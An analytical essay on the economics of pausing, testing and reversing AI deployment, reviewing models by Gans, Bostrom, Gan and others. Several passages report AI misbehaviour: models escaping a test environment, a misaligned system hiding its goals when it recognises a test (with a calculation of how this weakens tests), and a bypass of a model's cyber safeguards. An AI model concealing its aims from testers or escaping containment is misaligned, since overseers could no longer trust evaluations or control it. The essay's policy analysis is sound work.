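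The *Economic Policy* summary concludes that the case for a pause rests on learning about harms during it, so a society that can't learn in that time should push forward unless it is really worried. In the adoption example, that exception applies to a society that puts the chance of harm at 25%. It should not adopt AI if it will learn nothing, because the expected damage exceeds the benefit. A pause can also be useful without producing information. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that slower scaling gives people time to reduce the harm, for instance through safety research or new legal rules. Under the 2023 letter's proposal, developers would likewise have used the pause to write safety protocols.

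### Making harm less severe

Gans also considers policies that reduce the damage d, such as retraining for displaced workers or better defences against cyberattacks. He finds that when learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, these policies reduce the value of learning, because there is less damage to avoid. He infers that they would lower the rate of adoption.

This inference leaves out mitigation's direct effect, which is to reduce the expected damage from adoption. With learning by use and reversible adoption, one more unit of adoption is worth b − µd + δµ(d − b), provided that society would continue after seeing no harm. If mitigation lowers d by 1, the expected damage now falls by µ, while the value of learning falls by only δµ. Because δ is below 1, mitigation makes adoption more attractive overall, even though it weakens the argument for adopting AI in order to learn about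 it.

Society also needs an alternative to switch to if the AI it adopts proves harmful. Gans notes that nuclear power plant design followed early choices made for military reasons, which may have excluded safer and more efficient designs. He therefore favours public funding for kinds of AI that are not currently dominant. This funding would make adoption easier to reverse, which would strengthen the case for learning by use.

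### Testing on a small group

In Gans's model, 1% of full adoption gives only a 1% chance of discovering a harm. Many tests do far better than that. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study beta testing, in which a developer first releases a system to a limited group of users. If it has N potential users and the test includes m of them, the chance of obtaining useful information is

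(m/κ)^α for m below κ, and 1 from there on

Here κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of obtaining information, and α is below 1, so the first testers add the most to the chance of obtaining it. Even a successful test leaves some uncertainty, because long-run harms may differ from short-run harms.

If the expected harm is low enough, the developer should release the system to everyone at once. Otherwise, each tester adds an expected net harm to society, and the best test balances this harm against the value of a better decision about release. Suppose that α is 0.5, κ is 10% of potential users, and the information from the test would bring each potential user a later gain one-tenth as large as the expected net harm per tester. The best test then includes 2.5% of potential users and has a 50% chance of producing the information. If the later gain were at least one-fifth as large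 as the net harm per tester, the test should include the full 10%.

The results for adoption change considerably if a small test can reveal harm. In the adoption example, suppose a trial on a tenth of the economy is certain to reveal any harm. If adoption is irreversible, the best *a* is 0.1 at both µ = 0.15 and µ = 0.21, compared with 0.73 and 0.47 in Gans's version. If adoption is reversible, a pessimistic society with µ = 0.21 should also adopt only 0.1, whereas full adoption is best in Gans's version. Learning by use is therefore a reason to adopt only as much as is needed to reveal any harm, which may be very little.

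The amount of use needed to reveal a harm depends on the harm. A few thousand testers may be enough to reveal a harm to individual users, such as bad medical advice. If a harm arises only when most people use a system, such as a change in how elections work, κ may be close to the whole population. A small test would then mostly produce false reassurance if society treated the absence of harm as evidence of safety.

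In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which made Claude Mythos available only to a restricted group. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as the kind of testing their model predicts. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the only appropriate way to address the risks was to "ship product and learn". Both approaches rely on learning by use, but they involve very different numbers of people, and in their model the broader release is better only if the expected harm is low or a small test would reveal too little.

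Their treatment of irreversible release is less convincing. They handle it as a special case in which the second period has no weight, and conclude that a regulator should allow a system if and only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. That also removes any value from what society learns. This would be appropriate if the first release committed everyone, for example if a model could copy itself anywhere once a few people had it. But if a test commits only the testers, society can still decide about everyone else. In the adoption example with µ at 0.21, their rule would forbid the technology, although a limited trial is worthwhile even when the trial itself is irreversible.

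Developers in the model ignore most of the harm to others and may also be more optimistic than the regulator, so they test on too many people and release too often. A tax equal to the harm would solve this if developers and regulators held the same beliefs, but a developer who thinks the system is safe expects to pay little tax. If the regulator adjusted the tax for developers' beliefs, developers would have a reason to misstate them. Guerreiro and colleagues find that limiting the number of testers, then deciding whether to approve or withdraw the system, achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. This finding depends on test results being public, and a developer who learns privately poses a further problem.

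## Does expected safety testing argue for launching advanced AI sooner or later?

Safety researchers can make an AI system less likely to cause a catastrophe, or they can find out how likely it already is to cause one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) separates these two benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, although his simpler models combine them in a single rate of safety progress. Only finding out counts as learning in Epstein's theorem. Making a system safer changes the risk itself, and society can plan on that improvement without expecting to learn more about the risk.

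Either benefit can justify waiting, and one can make the other unnecessary. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and never launching 50. The chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, so launching now is worth 65 on average. Waiting reduces the value of launching by a tenth.

| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5 |
| A test reveals the risk | 65.5 |
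| Research halves the risk | 74.25 |
| Both | 74.25 |

The test is useful on its own because society would abandon the launch if the risk turned out to be 60%. Once research has halved the risk, the system is worth launching even in the worse case, so the test no longer affects the decision.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone. In each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die and miss the chance of a longer life, but safety researchers have time to reduce the risk of failure.

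In the simplest version, research reduces the risk by the same fraction every year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years. The decision-maker knows the starting risk and the rate of decline from the beginning, so they learn nothing new about the risk while they wait.

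Bostrom then lets the pace of research vary. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and he assumes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their own work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns:

- for the first 0.3 years, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year
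- for the next year, it falls by 25%
- for five more years, it falls by 5% or 10% a year
- after that, it falls by 2% a year

With these rates, 1.3 years of work on the real system reduces the risk by 48%, while five years of work before it exists reduces it by 23% or 41%. Bostrom therefore favours pausing after the system exists over delaying before it does. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts 0.3 or 1.3 years, ending just as progress slows. These scenarios also assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that they are mildly risk-averse.

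If the decision-maker could also speed up development, it would often do so as much as possible. Suppose that AGI is 20 years away, the risk is 20% today, and early research reduces it by 10% a year. If the decision-maker can't speed up development, the best plan is to launch AGI as soon as it exists, when the risk has fallen to 2.4%. If it fully controls the timing, the best plan is to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 10.5%, accepting the higher risk in order to launch 18.7 years sooner.

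Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that pauses could backfire in practice. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and a pause in one country might move the work to less careful developers elsewhere.

In these calculations, the argument for speed comes entirely from research that makes the system safer. To see what information about the risk adds, we need to treat the risk as uncertain.

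### What knowing the risk would change

Suppose that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay for a known risk *p* is

(1/r) · log[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if this is negative. Here r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Expected life-years change in a straight line with *p*, so a decision-maker who will never learn the risk should act as if it were 50%. The table compares this decision-maker with one who learns the risk at the start.

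| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if the risk stays unknown | Average delay if it is known | Average risk at launch if it stays unknown | Average risk at launch if it is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 11.6 years | 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 7.9 years | 19% | 14% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 3.4% | 3.0% |

If research is very slow, waiting isn't worthwhile at a risk of 50%, so the uninformed decision-maker launches at once. The informed one would wait 14 to 36 years if the risk were 80% or more, so information makes the average launch later. When research is faster, the uninformed decision-maker waits for years, and much of this time is wasted if the system was already safe, so information makes the average launch earlier.

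Expected safety testing can argue for launching either sooner or later, because the best delay is zero up to a certain level of risk and rises ever more slowly above it. If the estimated risk is near that level, the prospect of testing tends to lengthen the average delay, since bad results can extend the delay but good results can't cut it below zero. If the estimate is well above that level, testing tends to shorten the average delay, since a bad result adds less delay than an equally good result removes. With steady research, the information from testing never raises the average risk at launch, even when it brings the launch forward.

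### Tests that arrive along the way

In practice, developers learn about risk gradually, and Bostrom models this with a series of tests. The risk again starts at one of the seven levels, all equally likely. The system is tested each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 20% of the time. After each result, the decision-maker revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and either launches or keeps working.

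Suppose the system already exists and research will eventually slow to 5% a year. The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing lowers the risk to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. Further tests come after about seven months, twenty months and six years. The tests become less frequent because each one depends on further progress in safety.

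Bostrom compares this decision-maker with one that has no tests and must choose the length of the pause in advance. In the table, "research rate" is the yearly fall in risk both before the system exists and during the five-year phase after the burst of progress. Delays start when the system first exists.

| Years until the system exists | Research rate | Average delay without tests (years) | Average delay with tests (years) | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in welfare |
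|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 | 5.05 | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 | 4.23 | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 | 3.23 | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 | 3.03 | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 | 2.05 | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 | 1.09 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 | 0.93 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

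(Bostrom's description applies the seven risk levels to the moment the system first exists. His results instead match levels at the start of the earlier research, which has already reduced them by then.)

Tests make the average launch earlier in four scenarios and later in the other four, depending on how long the decision-maker would have paused without them. In the second row, it would have waited 6.3 years, until the last useful phase of research ended. Tests let it launch after 1.6 years on average if the system began at the lowest risk level, and they give it little reason to wait beyond 6.3 years even at the highest. In the third row, it would have waited only 1.3 years, so good results can save little time. Bad results can lead it to wait for years, and the average delay at the highest risk level is 5.5 years.

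Tests always raise welfare, even when they increase the risk. In the second row, the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9% because the decision-maker gives up some safety research to launch promising systems sooner. Bostrom attributes the small gains in welfare to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He also notes that tests have value only if decision-makers will act on them.

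### Launching and building

Expecting a safety test can strengthen the case for waiting until the result arrives, but never weaken it, even if testing makes the average launch earlier. The theory compares decisions made before any result arrives, and Fisher and Hanemann's proof about wild land applies directly to that choice because a later result cannot undo a launch. The average also includes decisions made after good results. In the second row of the table, passing the tests brings the launch forward.

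This reasoning assumes that a launch is all-or-nothing and that the tests do not depend on the launch. If developers can release a system in stages and withdraw it, limited use may reveal dangers that tests would miss, as in Gans's account of learning by use.

The prospect of testing can have the opposite effect on the decision to build. Researchers can test the real system only after it exists, so this case resembles offshore oil. If building is safe, the expected tests are a reason to build sooner, as is the safety research that the system makes possible. Bostrom does not calculate this effect, because he leaves tests out when he lets the decision-maker speed up development.

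But building the system may itself be dangerous. In Bostrom's main scenarios, the system poses no danger until launch, so the decision-maker can study it indefinitely without adding risk. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. If a system could cause a catastrophe during testing, the survival argument would count against building it early.

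### The value of a month's pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its growing computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The hazard again combines state risk from the existing system with step risk from each advance, and safety research reduces both for every later system.

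If development afterwards follows the same path as it would have done without the pause, a month's pause is worth

(protection from a month of safety research) × (hazard still to come) − (hazard while waiting)

At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual level of effort gives protection of 0.086, enough to remove about 8% of all later hazard. The first system adds only 0.002 of hazard in a month of waiting. Pausing for a month at the start therefore reduces the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

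Later pauses are worth less. By month 15.9, a pause at the usual level of safety research would do more harm than good, because the current system is so dangerous and so little of the hazard lies ahead. If the company moved the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, pausing would remain worthwhile until month 16.7.

This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan therefore tested the case where safety research becomes more productive as systems improve. He considered a 12-month pause in which the company moves capability research into safety. If the productivity of safety research triples over the period, it is still best to start the pause immediately. If half of what researchers learn about early systems also stops being useful for the final ones, the best time to start is month 9.2. Waiting until then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30%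 if the pause starts immediately.

The disagreement thus depends partly on how much researchers can learn from early systems and partly on how dangerous the final system is before launch. Bostrom's decision-maker can keep a finished system in the laboratory at no extra risk. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, and half of the hazard comes from operating the current system.

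### Who learns in Gan's model?

Gan's best-known figures come from a policy he calls learn-then-replay. The company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, development then takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

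The 8% and 75% figures assume different levels of productivity in safety research. The 8% applies if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. That is the lowest productivity at which the regulator can use the policy and keep both of its promises, which are to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. At the productivity assumed for the 75% figure, the policy would leave a risk of 2%.

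Both percentages are based on judgment rather than estimated from data. Gan takes the main judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026 in response to an open letter from AI company employees. They include the 18 months, the 75%, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if outside assessors enforced a limit on risk. Gan treats that limit as equivalent to a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. The model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would work that well.

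Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower, such as 25% from one forecasting group and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If the hazard were lower throughout and safety research stayed as productive, the benefit and the downside of a month's pause would shrink by the same proportion. The pause would save less but stop being worthwhile on the same date.

In the model, nobody knows how productive safety research is, and nobody finds out. The regulator commits to a rule that must work at every productivity it cannot rule out. The "learning" in learn-then-replay means accumulating safety techniques, and the regulator is no better informed at the end of it. The 8% is therefore a result about protection and does not measure the effect of anticipated learning.

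Gan's figures show how much information could be worth. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below that of the main scenario, the policy of this kind that sacrifices the fewest services would need only 7.5 months of full-time safety research and would sacrifice 4.1% of services instead of 13%. Both policies start by devoting all computing power to safety research. News that arrived during the first 7.5 months could therefore greatly reduce the loss without changing what the regulator should do at the start, as in Webster's climate results.

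### Whose lives count?

Most objections to Bostrom's paper concern its restriction to people alive today. Under this restriction, human extinction is only as bad as the early deaths of everyone now alive, because the loss of future generations is not counted. This makes long delays look harmful and large risks look acceptable.

The result is sensitive to this choice. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the simplest model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

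Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, and that it is useful to study one part of a complicated question at a time. His earlier work focused instead on future generations. His reply is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but a much weaker defence of the advice to move quickly. People who cared even moderately about future generations would find it hard to justify raising the risk from 2.4% to 10.5% to launch 18.7 years sooner.

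In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the restriction a "deniability clause" because it allows Bostrom to disown the reckless policies that his calculations seem to support. He also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live instead of asking what they want. Many people would refuse a substantial risk of extinction even in exchange for a thousand years of life. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

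In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered similar objections by comparing the calculations to advice for a patient considering surgery, who still makes the decision. The analogy fails on the point that matters most to Häggström, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

Other readers objected that superintelligence is not the only route to longer lives, a possibility Bostrom does consider. If the system already exists, its risk is 50%, and research will slow to 5% a year after the initial burst, the best pause is 1.3 years. It would rise to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine had already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He treats this medical progress as a variation and does not say how likely it is.

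The prospect of a test favours waiting for its result regardless of whose lives count, so these objections don't change that argument. They could, perhaps surprisingly, shift the effect of testing on the average launch date towards an earlier launch. People who care about future generations would wait longer without tests, so a good result could save them more time.

### How much can a test reveal?

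In Bostrom's tests, a system fails exactly as often as it would in a real launch, but without killing anyone. Even so, the decision-maker learns little from them about moderate risks. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, one pass raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 53%, and ten passes in a row raise it to 76%. The tests are much better at identifying extreme dangers. If the risk were equally likely to be 1% or 99%, a single pass would make the decision-maker 99% sure of the lower figure.

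The 2026 proposals require much finer measurements. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company's existential risk to, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. If the true risk were 1%, even 300 of Bostrom's tests would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures. Assessors would therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works. Gan wrote in November 2026 that nobody had measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and he acknowledges that his model idealises the measurement of the hazard itself.

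A system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with its developers', would probably understand its situation well enough to hide the conflict. He says growing evidence, including research by the AI company Anthropic, suggests that current systems are beginning to develop this awareness. He mentions this only in passing and does not show how often such awareness misleads testers.

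Concealment would make a pass less informative. Suppose that Bostrom's tests missed three out of every four failures. In the example above, passing the first test would lower the average risk from 40% to only 37%, instead of 24%. The expected test would be a weaker reason to wait, because its result would be less likely to change the decision. A decision-maker who did not know about the concealment would still believe that a pass had lowered the risk to 24%, and might launch a system that they would otherwise have kept working on.

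## What if those who learn of a danger cannot or will not act on it?

A test that correctly identifies a dangerous system makes no difference unless someone acts on the result. Every argument for taking more risk now because society will know more later depends on the assumption that later decisions will be based on the evidence.

### How reliable must the later decision be?

In the remedy example, an early remedy cost 5, a late one cost 8, and the danger had a 50% chance of causing a loss of 20. Waiting for news was better because society would pay the 8 only if the danger was real. Now let q be the chance that society actually pays for the late remedy when it should. Waiting then costs, on average,

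4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q

Acting now costs 5, so waiting is better only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. Without the news, waiting would cost 10 − 2q, so the news is worth 4q to a society that waits, and nothing if society never acts.

A larger possible loss calls for a more reliable response. The table keeps the other numbers the same:

| Loss if the danger is real and nobody acts | Chance of acting above which waiting is better |
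|---|---|
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

The probability of the danger matters too. If a loss of 20 had a 30% chance instead of 50%, waiting would be better as long as q was above 28%. "Learn then act" can therefore work with unreliable successors when the danger is modest and fairly unlikely, but they must be almost completely reliable when the possible loss is enormous and quite likely.

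In the pollution example with severities of 0 and 1, learning raised the best current emissions from 0.5 to 0.6, because society would cut its later emissions after bad news. Suppose that the later government may instead ignore the damage and emit 1 in any case:

| Chance that the later government takes account of the damage | Best *a* without learning | Best *a* with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
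| 67% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If a later government might fail to act on the damage from emissions, that is a reason to emit less now, whether or not we expect to learn more. That risk also reduces the effect of expected learning on current emissions, and the effect disappears if the later government is certain to ignore the damage.

Arguments for precaution also depend on society acting on what it learns. In the land example, waiting was worth 2 because society would develop the land after good news. If a temporary ban might stay in place even after good news, waiting is worth only 2 times the chance that society would then lift it. Developing at once is worth 1.5, so it is better if that chance is below 75%.

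### Successors who read the evidence differently

Some countries write precaution into law so that later governments cannot easily abandon it. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, define the precautionary principle as a cap on an activity that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Their example is Switzerland's 2017 vote to ban genetically modified crops for four years. Such a cap is useful only if decision-makers would otherwise do too much of the activity, so Martimort and Guillouet looked for a reason why this would happen.

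In their model, past activity adds up to a stock. Once the stock passes a tipping point, the hazard of an irreversible catastrophe jumps. If society knows where the tipping point is, or notices passing it, a decision-maker has no reason to depart from the original plan, and a cap only lowers welfare. They argue that if society cannot tell whether it has passed the tipping point, the decision-maker would like to commit to low activity but will later choose more. An early cap can then help, provided society is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on.

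Uncertainty alone does not create this conflict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society has already passed the tipping point, in which case the hazard is 10% a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that society has passed the tipping point falls to 27%, and the risk of a catastrophe in the following year is 2.6%. The original planner would have calculated the same 2.6% for year eleven if society survived that long, so survival alone is no reason to change the plan. But an official who ignored those ten years would still use 50% and estimate the next year's risk at 4.8%.

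In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) confirm that a single decision-maker can reach the best outcome by committing to a rule based on the stock alone. Someone who follows that rule can work out from the stock how much time has passed, and therefore what to believe. The conflict in the 2020 paper seems to arise because later decision-makers look at the stock but infer nothing from how long it took to build up.

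In a companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) assume a succession of officials who all take office with the same belief about the tipping point, whatever has happened before. They suggest that poor institutional memory or voters with distorted beliefs could cause this. A constitution cannot specify what these officials must do at every level of the stock, but it can impose a simple rule for a short initial period.

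If the officials think it more likely than society does that the tipping point has already been passed, the best rule is a cap on activity. Someone who thinks the hazard has already jumped has little reason to hold back, because more activity would not raise it further. If the officials are more optimistic than society that the tipping point is still ahead, they hold back too much, and the best rule is a minimum level of activity.

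Guillouet and Martimort prove that a cap is best for pessimistic officials when the tipping point, if it still lies ahead, is either close enough or far enough away. They leave the cases in between open. Their formula gives no cap when officials start with the same belief as society, so in this model forgetfulness justifies an initial cap only if officials are also biased. The two 2026 papers differ on how uncertainty about the tipping point affects precaution. *Institutional Design* describes it as strengthening precaution. In *Acting in the Darkness*, the solution for the same kind of uncertainty has more activity at first, and less later, than if the tipping point were known to lie ahead.

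The only evidence in the model is the absence of a catastrophe, which is always good news. The officials' failure therefore differs from the one in the remedy example, where society hears bad news and does nothing. Still, both failures make the later decision depend on who makes it. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons could preserve what earlier officials learned, and so reduce the need for blunt caps.

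A fixed cap has its own drawback. Because it stays in place whatever society learns, it makes precaution hard to correct as well as hard to abandon. Martimort and Guillouet mention that Austria banned nuclear power in 1978, arguably before greenhouse gases had become a strong public concern.

### Rivals who do not wait

Even a decision-maker who would follow the evidence may be unable to wait for it. Suppose the land in the earlier example goes to whoever develops it first, and a rival is 30% likely to take it before the news arrives. Waiting would be worth 2 without the rival, but is now worth only 70% of that, or 1.4. Developing now is worth 1.5, so the decision-maker develops without waiting for the news.

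Competition does not always have this effect. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that can each invest in a competing research project with uncertain returns. In one kind of equilibrium, fear of being beaten reduces the value of waiting, and one firm invests before the other. In another, both firms wait longer than a single firm would.

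The problem is worse when waiting mainly protects other people. This is why firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt new technology too early even without rivals. In a competitive market, a company that waits may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Rivalry also makes it harder to act on bad news. Suppose five companies sell the same dangerous technology and the late remedy works only if all of them withdraw it. If their decisions are independent, each company must be more than 96% likely to withdraw for waiting to be better than the early remedy. With ten companies, the figure is 98%. A regulator that could order all of them to stop would need to be only 83% likely to do so.

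### Agreements among countries

No such regulator exists for countries that share a danger. Political scientists and economists have disagreed about whether better information would help these countries cooperate. Oran Young argued that uncertainty makes agreement easier, because countries do not yet know which of them will win or lose. Richard Cooper thought that countries would cooperate only after most of the uncertainty was gone.

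Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, modeled identical countries that choose whether to join an agreement and then whether to pollute. Members do what is best for the group, while each non-member does what is best for itself. Kolstad and Ulph found that learning generally lowers the welfare countries can achieve through an agreement.

An example with twenty countries shows how. Each country that pollutes gains 100 but does damage of either 11 or 55, with equal odds, to each of the twenty, itself included. Every country would gain if all of them stopped, but each does better by polluting while the others hold back. An agreement to stop lasts only if the other members would give up when one member left. It therefore attracts just enough members to make cutting pollution worthwhile for the group, and that number is smaller when the damage is worse.

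| When countries learn the damage | Members if damage is 11 | Members if damage is 55 | Average gain to the world from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 4 | 2,240 |
| Before they decide whether to join | 10 | 2 | 1,600 |
| After joining, but before they choose emissions | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

If countries learn before joining, they form a large agreement when it matters little and a tiny one when it matters most. If they learn after joining, the two members cut their pollution only when the damage is 55. A world government would stop all pollution in either case, so the same information could neither help nor harm it.

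In this example, countries that expect news would do better to commit before it arrives. The commitment would have to hold even if the news is good, because at a damage of 11 the four members would prefer to go back to polluting.

The result depends on attitudes to risk. Very risk-averse countries might behave as though the worse damage had a 90% probability. Two members would then be enough to make cuts worthwhile without learning, so the agreement would shrink and its average gain would fall to 1,120. Learning before joining would be better. The result also depends on the model's assumption that every country faces the same damage. When the damage differs between countries, the same news may be bad for one and good for another.

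### Firms that know more than the regulator

A regulator may be willing and able to act but lack the evidence. Developers usually learn about their products first, and they may be satisfied with less reassurance than the public would want.

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being harmful, with the same benefit of 1 and damage of 5 as in the adoption example. Society would want to use it only if the chance of harm were below 20%. The firm bears half the damage, so it will proceed if the chance is below 40%. It runs a private test that never gives a false alarm but may miss harm.

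| Share of harmful technologies that the test detects | Chance of harm after a pass | What the firm does after a pass | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Holds back | 0 |
| 25% | 43% | Holds back | 0 |
| 50% | 33% | Proceeds | −0.5 |
| 90% | 9% | Proceeds | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0% | Proceeds | 0.5 |

The weakest tests have no effect, and the best ones help. But a test that detects between a third and three quarters of harmful technologies leaves society worse off than no test, because a pass reassures the firm even though the technology is still too risky for everyone else. The worst test is barely good enough to reassure the firm, and it leaves society worse off by 0.83 on average.

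Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this pattern weak optimism. In their model, a firm develops a technology step by step and becomes a little more confident after each step without bad news. Its confidence grows just fast enough for it to continue, while a regulator with the same information would stop. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since most of the time no disaster happens even when the danger is real.

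The regulator in the model does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the rule whose worst-case result is best. That rule is an adaptive quantity limit. The firm can develop or deploy the technology up to the limit without any additional tax, but not beyond it. The regulator loosens or tightens the limit as its own evidence changes.

Leaving use below the limit untaxed keeps the firm responsive to bad news. The firm is more willing to take risks than society, so if it chooses to stop, society would also want to stop if it had the same information. The hard limit is for cases where the firm wants to continue and society should not trust its reasons. In the example, a regulator that could not see the test result would still put the chance of harm at 50% and allow no use. This would prevent the loss that follows a mediocre result, but would also give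 up the gain of 0.3 that follows a good one.

### A limit on speed

In their later work, where learning comes both from use and with time, Koh and Sanguanmoo turn the quantity limit into an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm can have scaled a technology by each date. The regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own evidence. It sets that path as the cap, and the firm may go more slowly.

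The model has four main assumptions: the technology is either beneficial or harmful, nobody can scale it back, the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the firm gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does. Under these assumptions, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator controlled the technology itself, whatever the firm learns and however much its preferences differ from society's.

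No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The harder part of the proof shows that a firm's private knowledge cannot make things worse under the cap. A firm that goes more slowly than the cap allows gives up benefits now to keep the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when a firm so eager to proceed finds the delay worthwhile, society gains from it too.

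The cap depends on whether the regulator expects to learn more, not on whether the firm does. Suppose, in the adoption example, that the chance of harm is 15% and adoption cannot be reversed. If the regulator will learn nothing, it should allow full use from the start. If a public study will settle the question before the second period, it should allow no use in the first period. If only the firm will see the study, the cap again allows full use from the start, and society has to rely on the firm choosing to wait.

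A developer's assurance that it will learn from its own releases is therefore no reason to raise the cap. The regulator needs access to the results to benefit fully from that learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. Under some other rules, a firm could stop early in the hope of getting easier terms. The regulator has no reason to offer easier terms under the speed limit, because it can infer from an early stop that society should stop too.

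This removes one reason why a later decision might not follow the evidence, but the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society. The proof does not cover a new government with different aims or a rival firm outside the regulator's reach. After bad news, even a perfectly enforced limit can only stop the technology from growing further, because nobody in the model can scale it back.

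### Can AI deployment be reversed?

The clearest case of a withdrawal came in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

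The government acted on evidence when it ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models on 12 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. By 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again, but Mythos 5 was open only to US organisations that the government had approved.

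This shows that a government can quickly reverse the deployment of a model that runs on its developer's servers. It also shows that a restriction can end, which matters for the argument that precaution keeps options open. But Anthropic had released the models only days earlier, so few people could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for years would be much harder. The order also could not undo anything users had already done with the models.

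In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. This was before general release, so it shows that a government can slow a deployment but not that it can reverse one.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It was still technically able to withdraw a model, and did so under orders four months later, but its decision shows that a developer can take back a promise to stop before the time comes to keep it. Anyone relying on such a promise should use a lower value of q, especially if the developer's rivals have promised nothing.

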